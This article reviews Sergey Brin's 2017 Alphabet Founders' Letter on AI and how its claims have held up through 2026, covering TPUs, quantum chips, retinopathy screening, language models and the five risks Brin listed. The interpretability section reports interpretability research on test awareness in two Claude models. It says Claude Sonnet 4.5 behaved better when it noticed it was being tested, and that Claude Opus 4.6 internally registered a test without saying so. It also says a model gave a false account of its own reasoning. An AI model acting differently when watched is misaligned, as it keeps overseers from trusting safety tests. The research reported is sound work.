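# Sergey Brin's 2017 Alphabet Founders' Letter on artificial intelligence: what it said and how it has held up

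## What did Brin's letter say, and why did he write it then?

On 27 April 2018 Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page and was then president of its parent company Alphabet, published a *Founders' Letter* of roughly a thousand words to shareholders. He called the revival of artificial intelligence (AI) "the most significant development in computing in my lifetime" and asked five questions about its risks. He also predicted that Alphabet would continue to lead the field in both technology and ethics.

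The letter belongs to a series that began with Google's stock market listing in 2004. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, Page told prospective investors that he and Brin would take turns writing to them in each annual report. In 2015 Page added Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to the rotation, according to a note at the foot of Alphabet's *2018 Founders' Letter*. The 2018 letter was the first Brin had signed since 2014, according to the agency report in Profit's *Google must take greater responsibility* (2018). It was also the last by either founder, because Pichai wrote the next one and the archive of Alphabet's *Founders' Letters* ends with that letter. Brin stepped down as Alphabet's president in December 2019, when Alphabet (2019) announced that he and Page would stay on the board.

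Alphabet lists Brin's text as the 2017 letter because it opens the annual report for 2017. Shareholders received that report with the *Notice of 2018 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2018), dated 27 April. After the letter, the report contains the Form 10-K, the yearly filing that US law requires of listed companies. The letter is addressed to shareholders and is not part of that filing, which was finished earlier. Alphabet (2018) referred to the 10-K in its results of 23 April as already on file with the regulator, and the separate version of Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2017) starts at the cover page, with no letter.

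### Neural networks and a late convert

Brin was enthusiastic about machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its most successful form is the neural network, a system of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighting some connections more than others, and passes a result to the next layer. To train a network to recognise stop signs, engineers feed it labelled pictures, measure how wrong its answers are and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The engineers never write down what a stop sign looks like, and it is hard to tell from the finished weights how the network recognises one. One of Brin's five questions concerns this difficulty.

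Frank Rosenblatt proposed an early version of the idea, the perceptron, in 1957, and researchers revived it in the 1980s once they could train networks with intermediate layers. Interest declined again in the 1990s. A technical survey, *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017), attributes this to the difficulty of training networks with many layers and to competition from the support vector machine, an efficient rival method with a firmer mathematical basis. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues found a way to train many-layered networks in 2006, and in 2012 the neural network AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

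Brin wrote that when Google started, neural networks were "a forgotten footnote" left over from the AI winter of the 1980s, a collapse in funding for AI research and belief in it. He was right about how neural networks were regarded in 1998, when he and Page founded the company, but he compressed the history. The winter that began around 1987 first hit expert systems, which were programs that applied hand-written rules, and the special computers that ran them. Neural network research did well in the 1980s and declined in the 1990s.

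He had shared that opinion himself. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 18 January 2017, fifteen months before the letter, he recalled that in the 1990s "everybody knew that AI didn't work". He said of the revolution under way in his own company, "I didn't pay attention to it at all, to be perfectly honest" (World Economic Forum, *Google co-founder Sergey Brin*, 2017). According to Kuo's *An Insight, An Idea with Sergey Brin* (2017), Brin had been running Google X, the division for long-shot projects, which included a neural network project called Google Brain. In 2011 Jeff Dean, one of its lead researchers, told him that the computer had made a picture of a cat, and Brin brushed him off. By the time he spoke at Davos, Google Brain's work had reached nearly every main Google product. Pichai, in his own letter for Alphabet, remembered the cat as the point at which he saw that machine learning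 was going to work.

When Brin was asked at Davos what the new networks might do, he said, "I think it's impossible to forecast accurately." He still made a loose forecast in the letter.

### The spring of 2018

Brin's letter came out when it did because Alphabet publishes these letters ahead of its annual meeting, which in 2018 fell on 6 June. The news at the time probably influenced his choice of subject, although he never said so.

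In March reports had emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. That same month a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the first death of its kind. *Silicon Valley has outgrown the time of being 'wide-eyed and idealistic'*, a Business Insider article reprinted by Pulse, placed the letter in the context of both events and of wider anger about propaganda and hate speech online. Regulators in Europe and Washington were also examining Google's data collection and market power, and its employees were petitioning against its work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. On the day the letter appeared, Alphabet's board advised investors to vote against all seven shareholder proposals, including requests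 for reports on lobbying, gender pay and the policing of content.

Brin mentions none of this by name in the letter. He came closest when he wrote that people around the world were raising "very legitimate and pertinent issues" about technology, and when he listed the testing of self-driving cars among the safety problems researchers were working on.

### The letter from start to finish

Brin began with the opening lines of Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, which set the best of times beside the worst. The passage let him present hope and worry together and gave him two of his section headings. One of them, "The Spring of Hope", is also a play on the term "AI winter".

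Brin first discussed hardware, under the heading "Computation Explosion". He compared chips by how many floating point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) they perform per second. The Pentium II processors of Google's first year performed about 100 million, and the graphics processors (GPUs) of 2018 about 20 trillion. Google's own tensor processing units (TPUs), chips for running and training neural networks, reached 180 trillion. He then turned to quantum computers, which can solve certain specialised problems exponentially faster than ordinary machines. If Google's prototype with 72 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) succeeded, he wrote, it would take millions of conventional computers to emulate it. For an error-corrected machine with 333 qubits, he gave a speedup of 1 followed by a hundred zeros, or a googol, the number Google is named after.

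He gave several causes for the boom. Moore's law, the long-running trend toward more transistors per chip, still held, though some of its traditional measures had slowed. Video games and, to his surprise, cryptocurrencies had raised demand for GPUs. The most important cause, he wrote, was machine learning, which depends on fast chips and is also companies' main reason to develop faster ones.

Brin then turned to AI. In his most quoted sentence, he ranked it above every other computing development of his lifetime. He was 44, so that included the spread of the personal computer, the web and the smartphone. As evidence, he listed eleven uses at Google and its sister companies. Neural networks recognised images in Google Photos and objects on the road for Waymo, the self-driving car business. They translated more than 100 languages and captioned over a billion YouTube videos. They helped doctors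 diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and astronomers find new planetary systems. One item, AutoML, used neural networks to design better ones.

Nearly every item on the list is a narrow task. None involves conversing freely or writing at length; the closest are the Google Home speaker's speech and the software that suggested short email replies. Brin left out the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which Google researchers had published ten months earlier. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin (2025) admitted that the company "didn't take it all that seriously" at the time.

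Brin then asked how AI would affect employment across different sectors. He also asked of AI systems, "How can we understand what they are doing under the hood?", a problem researchers now study as interpretability. He raised the question of how to measure fairness, which in practice means whether a system treats different groups equally well. Finally, he asked how AI tools might manipulate people and whether they were safe.

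Brin answered none of these questions. He told shareholders that "serious thought and research" was going into all of them, but he elaborated only on safety and not on the other four. He used the word "safety" broadly, to cover everything from "fears of sci-fi style sentience" to the checking of self-driving cars.

In place of answers Brin named four initiatives, and the annual report prints a web address for each:

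- *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post of June 2016 on Google's research blog about practical safety problems in machine learning
- DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Alphabet owned
- PAIR, the People + AI Research Initiative, a Google programme on how people and AI systems work together
- the Partnership on AI, a body that Google had helped to found with other large technology companies

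All four were already under way, and Brin announced no new money, rule or deadline. His prediction comes immediately after this list.

The rest of the letter is more like an ordinary company update. Brin reported that seven Google products each had more than a billion monthly users. He wrote that Google had to develop its products "with ever more care and thoughtfulness" because expectations of technology vary with nationality, culture and politics. He was "cautiously optimistic" about the decision to split the company into Google and its sister businesses, and cited Waymo's 5 million miles of testing and some early drone deliveries in Australia. In the final section he conceded that technology companies had tended to be "wide-eyed and idealistic" about their inventions, but he still thought these inventions had overwhelmingly improved people's lives. He ended by saying that the way forward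 called for "deep responsibility, care, and humility", and that this was Alphabet's goal.

### How the press read it

In a Bloomberg report, *Alphabet's Brin Stresses Humility in Midst of Big Tech Backlash*, Bergen (2018) contrasted the letter's "decidedly somber note" with the usual quirkiness of these letters. Pulse called the change in tone striking and noted that Brin had sometimes dismissed public worries about new technology as "hypothetical situations".

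Some coverage made the letter sound more alarming than it was. The Independent's *Google founder warns of AI's 'sci-fi style sentience' potential* opened with the doomsday scenarios of science fiction. But Brin mentioned sentience only once, as the most extreme in a range of concerns, and did not call it likely.

The better criticisms were about what Brin left out. Bergen observed that he did not directly address the heated dispute inside Google over a Pentagon contract. Profit noted that he said nothing about Google's dominance in search advertising, privacy or misinformation, and found no specific action that the company would take. The Register's *Google founder Sergey Brin promises to protect humanity from AI* mocked the letter by adding a sixth question to Brin's list, whether AI would serve ads really well. The joke has a point, since advertising was Google's main business and an obvious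 place to look for manipulation. In Brin's defence, a yearly overview is an odd place to settle a contract dispute, though he did mention that Nest, a maker of smart-home devices, had returned to Google.

### Claims, a prediction and some promises

The letter mixes several kinds of statement, and each needs its own test.

| Kind of statement | Examples from the letter | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
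| Factual claim | TPUs perform 180 trillion operations per second; Google Translate covers over 100 languages | Technical records from 2018 |
| Judgement | AI is the most significant development in computing in Brin's lifetime | Comparison with the web and the smartphone, with the benefit of later events |
| Conditional claim | A 333-qubit error-corrected machine would bring a googol-fold speedup | Quantum theory, and the machine itself if anyone builds it |
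| Prediction | Machine learning keeps evolving rapidly, and Alphabet stays a leader in its technology and its ethics | The course of the field since 2018 |
| Promise | Google will take more care over its products; Alphabet will act with responsibility and humility | The company's conduct |

Only one sentence in the letter is an explicit forecast. "I expect machine learning technology to continue to evolve rapidly," Brin wrote, and he expected Alphabet to remain "a leader — in both the technological and ethical evolution of the field". The sentence predicts rapid progress, technical leadership and ethical leadership, and it comes true only if all three predictions do. Someone who was 90% sure of each, and thought them independent, should have been only about 73% sure of all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Judging them separately is fairer and more informative.

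Brin attached no probability to any of them, so they can't be graded the way forecasts usually are. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not; lower scores are better.

The wording also makes the claim hard to prove wrong. "Rapidly" has no baseline, and Alphabet could fall to second or third place and still be "a leader". "Continue" assumes that Alphabet already led in ethics in 2018, which the employees petitioning against Project Maven might have disputed. Ethical leadership could mean behaving better than rivals or shaping the rules that the whole field adopts, and a company might do one without the other.

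That last part is also partly a promise. Brin could not control how fast machine learning advanced, but he was president of Alphabet and sat on its board, and the share structure Google set up in 2004 was meant to keep its founders in charge. In expecting his company to lead in ethics, he was partly predicting his own decisions, so a failure there would count against him more heavily than a wrong guess about the technology.

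Brin's forecast has no date, and that gap is harder to fill. In 2004 Page wrote that the founders planned around scenarios three to five years ahead, and he admitted that good multi-year predictions in technology were difficult. On that horizon, Brin's forecast would have come due between 2021 and 2023. As of December 2026, more than eight years have passed since the letter. The choice of date matters most for judging technical leadership, because a company can lose a lead and regain it.

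## Did AI and Google's technology advance as the letter expected?

Machine learning kept advancing rapidly after 2018, and Google is still one of its leading developers. But the biggest advance came from large language models, which Brin's letter did not mention. Google trailed OpenAI in this area for much of 2022 to 2025.

### The chip figures

Brin's arithmetic in Alphabet's *2017 Founders' Letter* is correct. His figure for a GPU, 20 trillion operations per second, is 200,000 times the Pentium II's 100 million, as he wrote. The TPU's 180 trillion is 1.8 million times the Pentium II's figure.

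The TPU figure, however, is for a board of four chips. Google's Hot Chips slides, *Cloud TPU Codesign* (2019), give 180 trillion for the "Cloud TPU v2 Board", and *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019) confirms that each basic device held four chips. The figure for one chip is therefore about 45 trillion, or 450,000 times that of the Pentium II.

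Part of the gain since 1998 came from using less precise arithmetic, which also complicates the comparison. A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or fewer bits, and shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so more of those circuits fit on a chip. According to Dean, a multiplier for the standard 32-bit format needs 576 of the small circuits called full adders, while one for bfloat16, the 16-bit format these TPUs use, needs 64. Bfloat16 covers the same range of sizes as the 32-bit format but keeps fewer significant digits, which neural networks tolerate better than many scientific calculations do.

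Brin also made TPUs look better against GPUs than they were. His figure of 20 trillion operations per second for GPUs fits Nvidia's P100, which came out in 2016. Its successor, the V100, was already on sale when he wrote and reached about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. That is nearly three times the speed of one TPU chip on the board Brin cited.

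*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced Google's newest TPUs, two additions to the eighth generation, on 9 November 2026. The 8i Max combines two 8i chips in one package. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gave the speed of a single 8i as 10.1 quadrillion operations per second, and that of the 8t, a chip for training, as 12.6 quadrillion. Google has not published the 8i Max's speed, but Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* estimated it at about 20.2 quadrillion by doubling the 8i figure. All these numbers are for 4-bit arithmetic, which is much less precise than the arithmetic Brin's board did.

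In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* listed the whole eighth generation as "coming soon", so customers could not yet use any of these chips. The fairest comparison is with the previous generation, Ironwood. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists its speed in 16-bit arithmetic as 2,307 trillion operations per second, about 51 times that of one chip from Brin's board.

| Hardware | Operations per second | Number format | Multiple of the Pentium II |
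|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium II, 1998 | 100 million | Brin gave none | 1 |
| GPU in Brin's letter | 20 trillion | Brin gave none | 200,000 |
| TPU v2, board of four chips | 180 trillion | 16-bit | 1.8 million |
| TPU v2, one chip | 45 trillion | 16-bit | 450,000 |
| Ironwood, one chip | 2,307 trillion | 16-bit | 23 million |
| TPU 8t, one chip | 12,600 trillion | 4-bit | 126 million |
| TPU 8i Max, two chips in a package | about 20,200 trillion | 4-bit | about 202 million |

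The speed of whole systems grew much more than that of single chips, because engineers learned to link more chips together. In 2017 Google could join its boards into a "pod" with a peak of 11.5 quadrillion operations per second, according to The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google’s New Second-Generation TPU*. An Ironwood pod links 9,216 chips and is about 1,850 times as fast in the same 16-bit arithmetic. Google prefers to quote the pod's 8-bit speed, which it called more than 24 times that of El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* notes that El Capitan's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, so this comparison has the same flaw as Brin's.

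Brin gave too much credit to Moore's law, the first cause he listed for the boom, though he conceded that some measures had slowed. Dean reported that the performance of general-purpose processors had doubled every 18 months until 2003 and that experts now expected it to double only every 20 years. Most of the later gains came from chips built for one kind of work.

Brin was right that machine learning was driving the development of chips. Dean recalled that Google's researchers had a much better speech recogniser in about 2012, but a rough calculation showed that running it on ordinary processors would mean doubling the number of computers in the company's data centres. Google started designing TPUs to avoid that.

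### A googol and a 72-qubit chip

Brin chose 333 qubits as a joke about Google's name. A set of n qubits has 2^n basic states, one for every possible string of n zeros and ones, and 2^333 is about 1.75 × 10^100, just over a googol. With 332 qubits, there would be fewer than a googol states.

But having many states does not by itself make a quantum computer faster. To describe 333 qubits completely, an ordinary computer would have to store an amplitude for each possible string of 333 bits, a number that determines how likely that string is to appear when someone measures the qubits. The measurement yields only one string, and the other amplitudes are lost. A quantum algorithm helps only if its steps make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out and those of right answers build up. Researchers know how to do this for a few kinds of problem. Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers,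 for example, uses a repeating pattern in the arithmetic. When a problem has no such pattern, the gain is far smaller. Lov Grover's search algorithm, the best possible for an unordered list, would reduce the steps needed to search 2^333 entries from about 10^100 to about 10^50, which is still too many to ever finish.

Brin limited his claim to "a specialized class of problems", and at Stanford in December 2025 he again described quantum algorithms as suited to "very particular structured problems". A googol-fold speedup fairly describes only one task, simulating the quantum computer itself by brute force.

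His claim about the 72-qubit prototype concerned that task, and it holds up better. Storing 2^72 amplitudes at 8 bytes each takes about 38 billion terabytes. Divided among a million computers, that is 38,000 terabytes of memory each, so Brin's "millions" was, if anything, low. However, other methods avoid storing every amplitude, and they have improved a great deal since 2018.

The prototype was a chip called Bristlecone. *A Preview of Bristlecone, Google's New Quantum Processor* (Kelly, 2018) had announced it seven weeks before the letter and warned that a large number of qubits is useless without low error rates. Google wanted to use the chip for a calculation that no supercomputer could do. According to a statement in HotHardware's *Google Thrusts Its 72-Qubit Bristlecone Processor Into The Nascent Quantum Computing Realm*, Google thought 49 qubits would be enough if they could run more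 than 40 successive layers of operations with an error rate below 0.5% on each two-qubit operation.

Google announced such a calculation in October 2019, but on a different chip, Sycamore, which had 53 working qubits. Sycamore finished a sampling task in 200 seconds that Google estimated would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years. By 2022, physicists in Beijing had done the same task in about 15 hours with 512 GPUs.

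Error correction, which Brin's 333-qubit machine would need, has progressed further. It spreads one "logical" qubit over many physical ones so that the machine can detect and repair faults. In December 2024 Google showed on its 105-qubit Willow chip that a logical qubit's error rate roughly halved each time Google enlarged the grid of physical qubits protecting it. The largest grid used about 100 physical qubits.

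In October 2026, *Bringing the magic* (Rosenfeld and Gidney, 2026) reported a further step on the same chip. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate the operations that are easy to protect from errors, so those operations alone give no advantage. Gaining an advantage also requires specially prepared "magic states", and a faulty one spoils the calculation. Google's method grows these states while checking them for errors and discards the bad ones. *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the method used 54 of Willow's qubits, reduced errors about 40-fold and produced states that were 99.99% accurate.

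That is progress toward an error-corrected computer, but the machine Brin described is still far off. At 100 physical qubits for each logical one, it would need about 33,000 physical qubits, more than 300 times as many as Willow has. Long calculations require lower error rates than Willow's, which would take even more qubits.

### From eye scans to AI that improves AI

Brin's list of uses for AI included helping doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The damage can eventually cause blindness, but early treatment can usually prevent this. Specialists look for the damage in photographs of the retina, and many countries have too few specialists to screen everyone with diabetes.

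The claim rested mainly on a study that Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2016. They trained a neural network on about 128,000 retinal photographs that 54 eye doctors had graded, then tested it on two separate collections. On the larger one, of nearly 10,000 photographs, the network was set to avoid false alarms and caught 90% of the cases that needed a specialist while clearing 98% of the rest. The result was impressive, but it came from stored photographs rather than from use in a clinic.

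Conditions in ordinary clinics were harder. From late 2018, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed nurses using the system in 11 clinics in Thailand. Patients there had waited up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading, and the network could give one within minutes. But in the first six months it rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs nurses submitted because they were too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and slow internet connections held up the queue. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong.

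A larger Thai trial, which Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, was more encouraging. At nine primary care sites, the network analyzed each patient's photographs on the spot, and a retina specialist then checked the result. Among 7,651 patients, the network detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists, and both correctly identified about 95% of the patients who were not at risk. The trial had no control group and did not measure whether fewer people went blind.

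Google said the system had supported about 600,000 screenings by October 2024, and its partners in India and Thailand planned 6 million more over ten years. Brin's example was sound, but in April 2018 the system was more a promising research result than an established medical service.

AutoML was only one line in Brin's list, but it looks more important now. In the early version, one network proposed designs for another. A program trained each design, measured its accuracy and used the score to improve the next proposal. The method found image-recognition networks that beat the best human designs, but it needed roughly 50 times the usual computing.

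Dean suggested in 2019 that a similar approach could help lay out chips, by treating the placement of components as a game that a network learns to win. Google later used such a system in designing TPUs, although other chip researchers have disputed how much it improves on existing software.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends the idea from neural networks to computer programs in general. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, writes variations on a program, automatic tests score them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Google reported these gains:

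- A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered on average 0.7% of the computing capacity in its data centres worldwide.
- A rewritten piece of Gemini's own training code ran 23% faster, which shortened the training of Gemini by 1%.
- A new procedure for multiplying certain 4 × 4 matrices needed 48 multiplications; the previous best, from 1969, needed 49.

The one per cent gain is modest, and Google measured it itself. The method also works only where a program can score the results automatically, which excludes much research. Still, AutoML was designing networks to sort pictures in 2018, and by 2025 a Google model was speeding up its own training.

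### The missing language models

Brin's letter did not mention the transformer, the design behind large language models. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, had introduced it in the June 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*.

Earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, so they tended to lose information from early words. A transformer compares every word with every other and calculates how much each should influence the interpretation of the rest. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", it can learn to connect "it" with "trophy". It makes these comparisons in parallel, as large matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs and TPUs very well, so developers could make transformers bigger and train them on far more text.

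In fairness to Brin, few people foresaw the transformer's importance in April 2018. "Attention Is All You Need" had tested the design mainly on translation, where it set a new record for English to German. OpenAI published its first GPT model, a transformer trained to predict the next word, that June, and Google's BERT followed in October. A shareholder letter is also unlikely to discuss an unproven design.

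Google's slowness afterwards is harder to excuse. At Stanford, Brin said the company "for sure messed up" by investing too little in the computing power needed to scale up the transformer and by being "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He added that OpenAI "ran with it", with the help of people who had left Google, such as Ilya Sutskever.

The first of these admissions is striking because Brin had opened his letter with the rapid growth in computing power and the machine learning that drove it. Google had the design, the chips and the data centres but did not combine them at sufficient scale. Fear of embarrassment was probably not Google's only reason for holding chatbots back. A program that answers questions directly threatens the search results pages on which Google sells advertising, and Brin did not mention this motive in that answer.

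His forecast of rapid progress came true regardless of who was ahead. He gave no baseline for "rapidly", but progress in the years before the letter can serve as one. In the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the winning program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 2.3% in 2017, according to Dean. A person with about 20 hours of practice gets just over 5% wrong.

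By late 2026, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The Live Science article *"Why would you ruin your career?"* reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. The agents showed that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. A mathematician who had been working on the problem disputes the credit, but a computer has checked the proof.

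In December Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups. Class groups measure how far unique factorisation into primes fails in larger number systems. Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* that AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work under a mathematician's guidance. Most of Brin's examples from 2018 look modest compared with these results.

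### Is Alphabet still a leader?

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was the hardest test of Brin's forecast. Google had comparable technology but no chatbot open to the general public, and its managers treated the launch as an emergency. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. That April, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind.

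Five years after the letter, a reader could reasonably have called its forecast half wrong. Google was behind in the product that mattered most to the public, but it was still at the front of research. DeepMind's AlphaFold had learned to predict the shapes of proteins, work that earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Google caught up in 2025. Gemini 3, released on 18 November, went to the top of LMArena, a ranking in which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to his staff. Google's lead was short, as Anthropic released a model with better coding scores within a week of Gemini 3's release, and OpenAI responded in December. Delays followed in 2026, and Google reorganised its AI work that August.

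As of December 2026, Gemini 4 is among the strongest publicly available models, along with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This fits Brin's modest phrase, "a leader". Google has not been the sole leader, except perhaps for a few days in November 2025.

Few of Alphabet's rivals in AI models have chips of their own. Package for package, Alphabet's chips are slower than competing ones. Tom's Hardware compared the 8i Max's 20.2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second with 40 quadrillion for AMD's MI455X and 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Google makes up for this by linking very large numbers of chips, and Gupta and Mugazambi wrote that a single training cluster can now contain more than a million. According to Vahdat, TPUs have nearly 100 outside customers, including other leading AI laboratories. One of them, Anthropic, agreed in October 2025 to use up to a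 million TPUs, and it uses Google's chips to train and run some of Gemini's strongest competitors.

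## What has happened on the five risks Brin asked about?

None of Brin's five questions has a full answer, but researchers know much more about each than they did in 2018. AI has not caused mass unemployment, though it may be making it harder to get a first job in some occupations. Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside a model, but they no longer expect a complete explanation soon. Models still treat some groups differently, and chatbots can change people's political views. Waymo's cars have a good safety record, but some language models have broken into real companies' systems during tests.

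### Employment

In 2018 economists had little data on this question, and their forecasts differed widely. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks within each job and estimated 9%.

The most closely watched evidence now comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace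 with the others, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay barely changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, judging by records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use AI more as an aid.

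Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused all this. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the update, notes that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The first version of the study, in August 2025, led with a 13% decline adjusted for changes at each firm. Such estimates have since become more sensitive to the choice of method, and the authors now lead with the simpler comparison.

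Two of the study's critics, Iscenko and Curto Millet, work for Google. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they blamed interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Advertised vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked that spring, months before ChatGPT was released. Nearly half of the decline in the two occupations the study highlighted, software engineering and customer service, had happened by June 2023, when few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot.

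They also pointed out that when workers are grouped by age, a general hiring freeze can look as if it singled out the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and all hiring stops for a year. Everyone gets a year older and nobody replaces the 22-year-olds, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter without any dismissals, while the older groups stay the same size.

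Their employer sells AI, but the argument has independent support. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. These records miss many people who never got a first job, because they often cannot claim benefits, so the team also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that graduates from 2021 onward were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release.

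Interest rates explain the slump in 2022 and 2023 well, but they explain less well why the gap kept widening until June 2026, long after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after controlling for each occupation's exposure to rate rises. The slump probably began for other reasons, and AI has since added to it by an amount nobody has measured. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (November 2026) also describes the size and cause of the effect as unresolved.

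AI's effect on the workforce as a whole is small so far. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with some 1.6 million total US layoffs a month. The count excludes jobs that firms left unfilled, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Announced job cuts blamed on AI reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October.

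AI's effects on employment have varied widely across the "different sectors" Brin asked about. Goldman saw AI holding back employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service, while construction work linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of freelance work in which demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose 24%.

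Larger job losses may still come. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman estimate that the transition could displace up to 9% of workers, mostly during downturns. Since the early 1980s, routine jobs such as clerical work have likewise disappeared in steps during recessions, and they have not come back.

### What happens under the hood

By 2018, researchers at Google and elsewhere could generate the picture that most strongly activated a single unit in an image network. They could show that one unit responded to dogs' ears and another to wheels, but they could not trace how the whole network reached an answer.

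Language models made this harder. At each step a model represents the text as activations, long lists of numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself because the model uses the same numbers to represent many ideas. From 2023 researchers relied heavily on sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of "features". Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer.

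In 2025 Anthropic traced how its Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the sum, while another computes the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. So a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right. The tracing method gave researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

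In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering models. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team called that goal "far out of reach", though it did not rule out that others might achieve it. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations, which turned out to be a poor guide to their usefulness. For instance, the team had expected detectors built from the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

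Its leading example of useful work came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests and measured a 0% rate of bad behaviour. The model had become better at noticing tests and behaved well in them. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without fully understanding how the model works. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concluded that simple steering of this kind had beaten more complex methods.

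A newer technique translates activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training favours informative descriptions because the rebuilding fails when a description leaves out too much. With it, Anthropic found cases where Claude Opus 4.6's activations represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and the researchers had to confirm their findings by other means.

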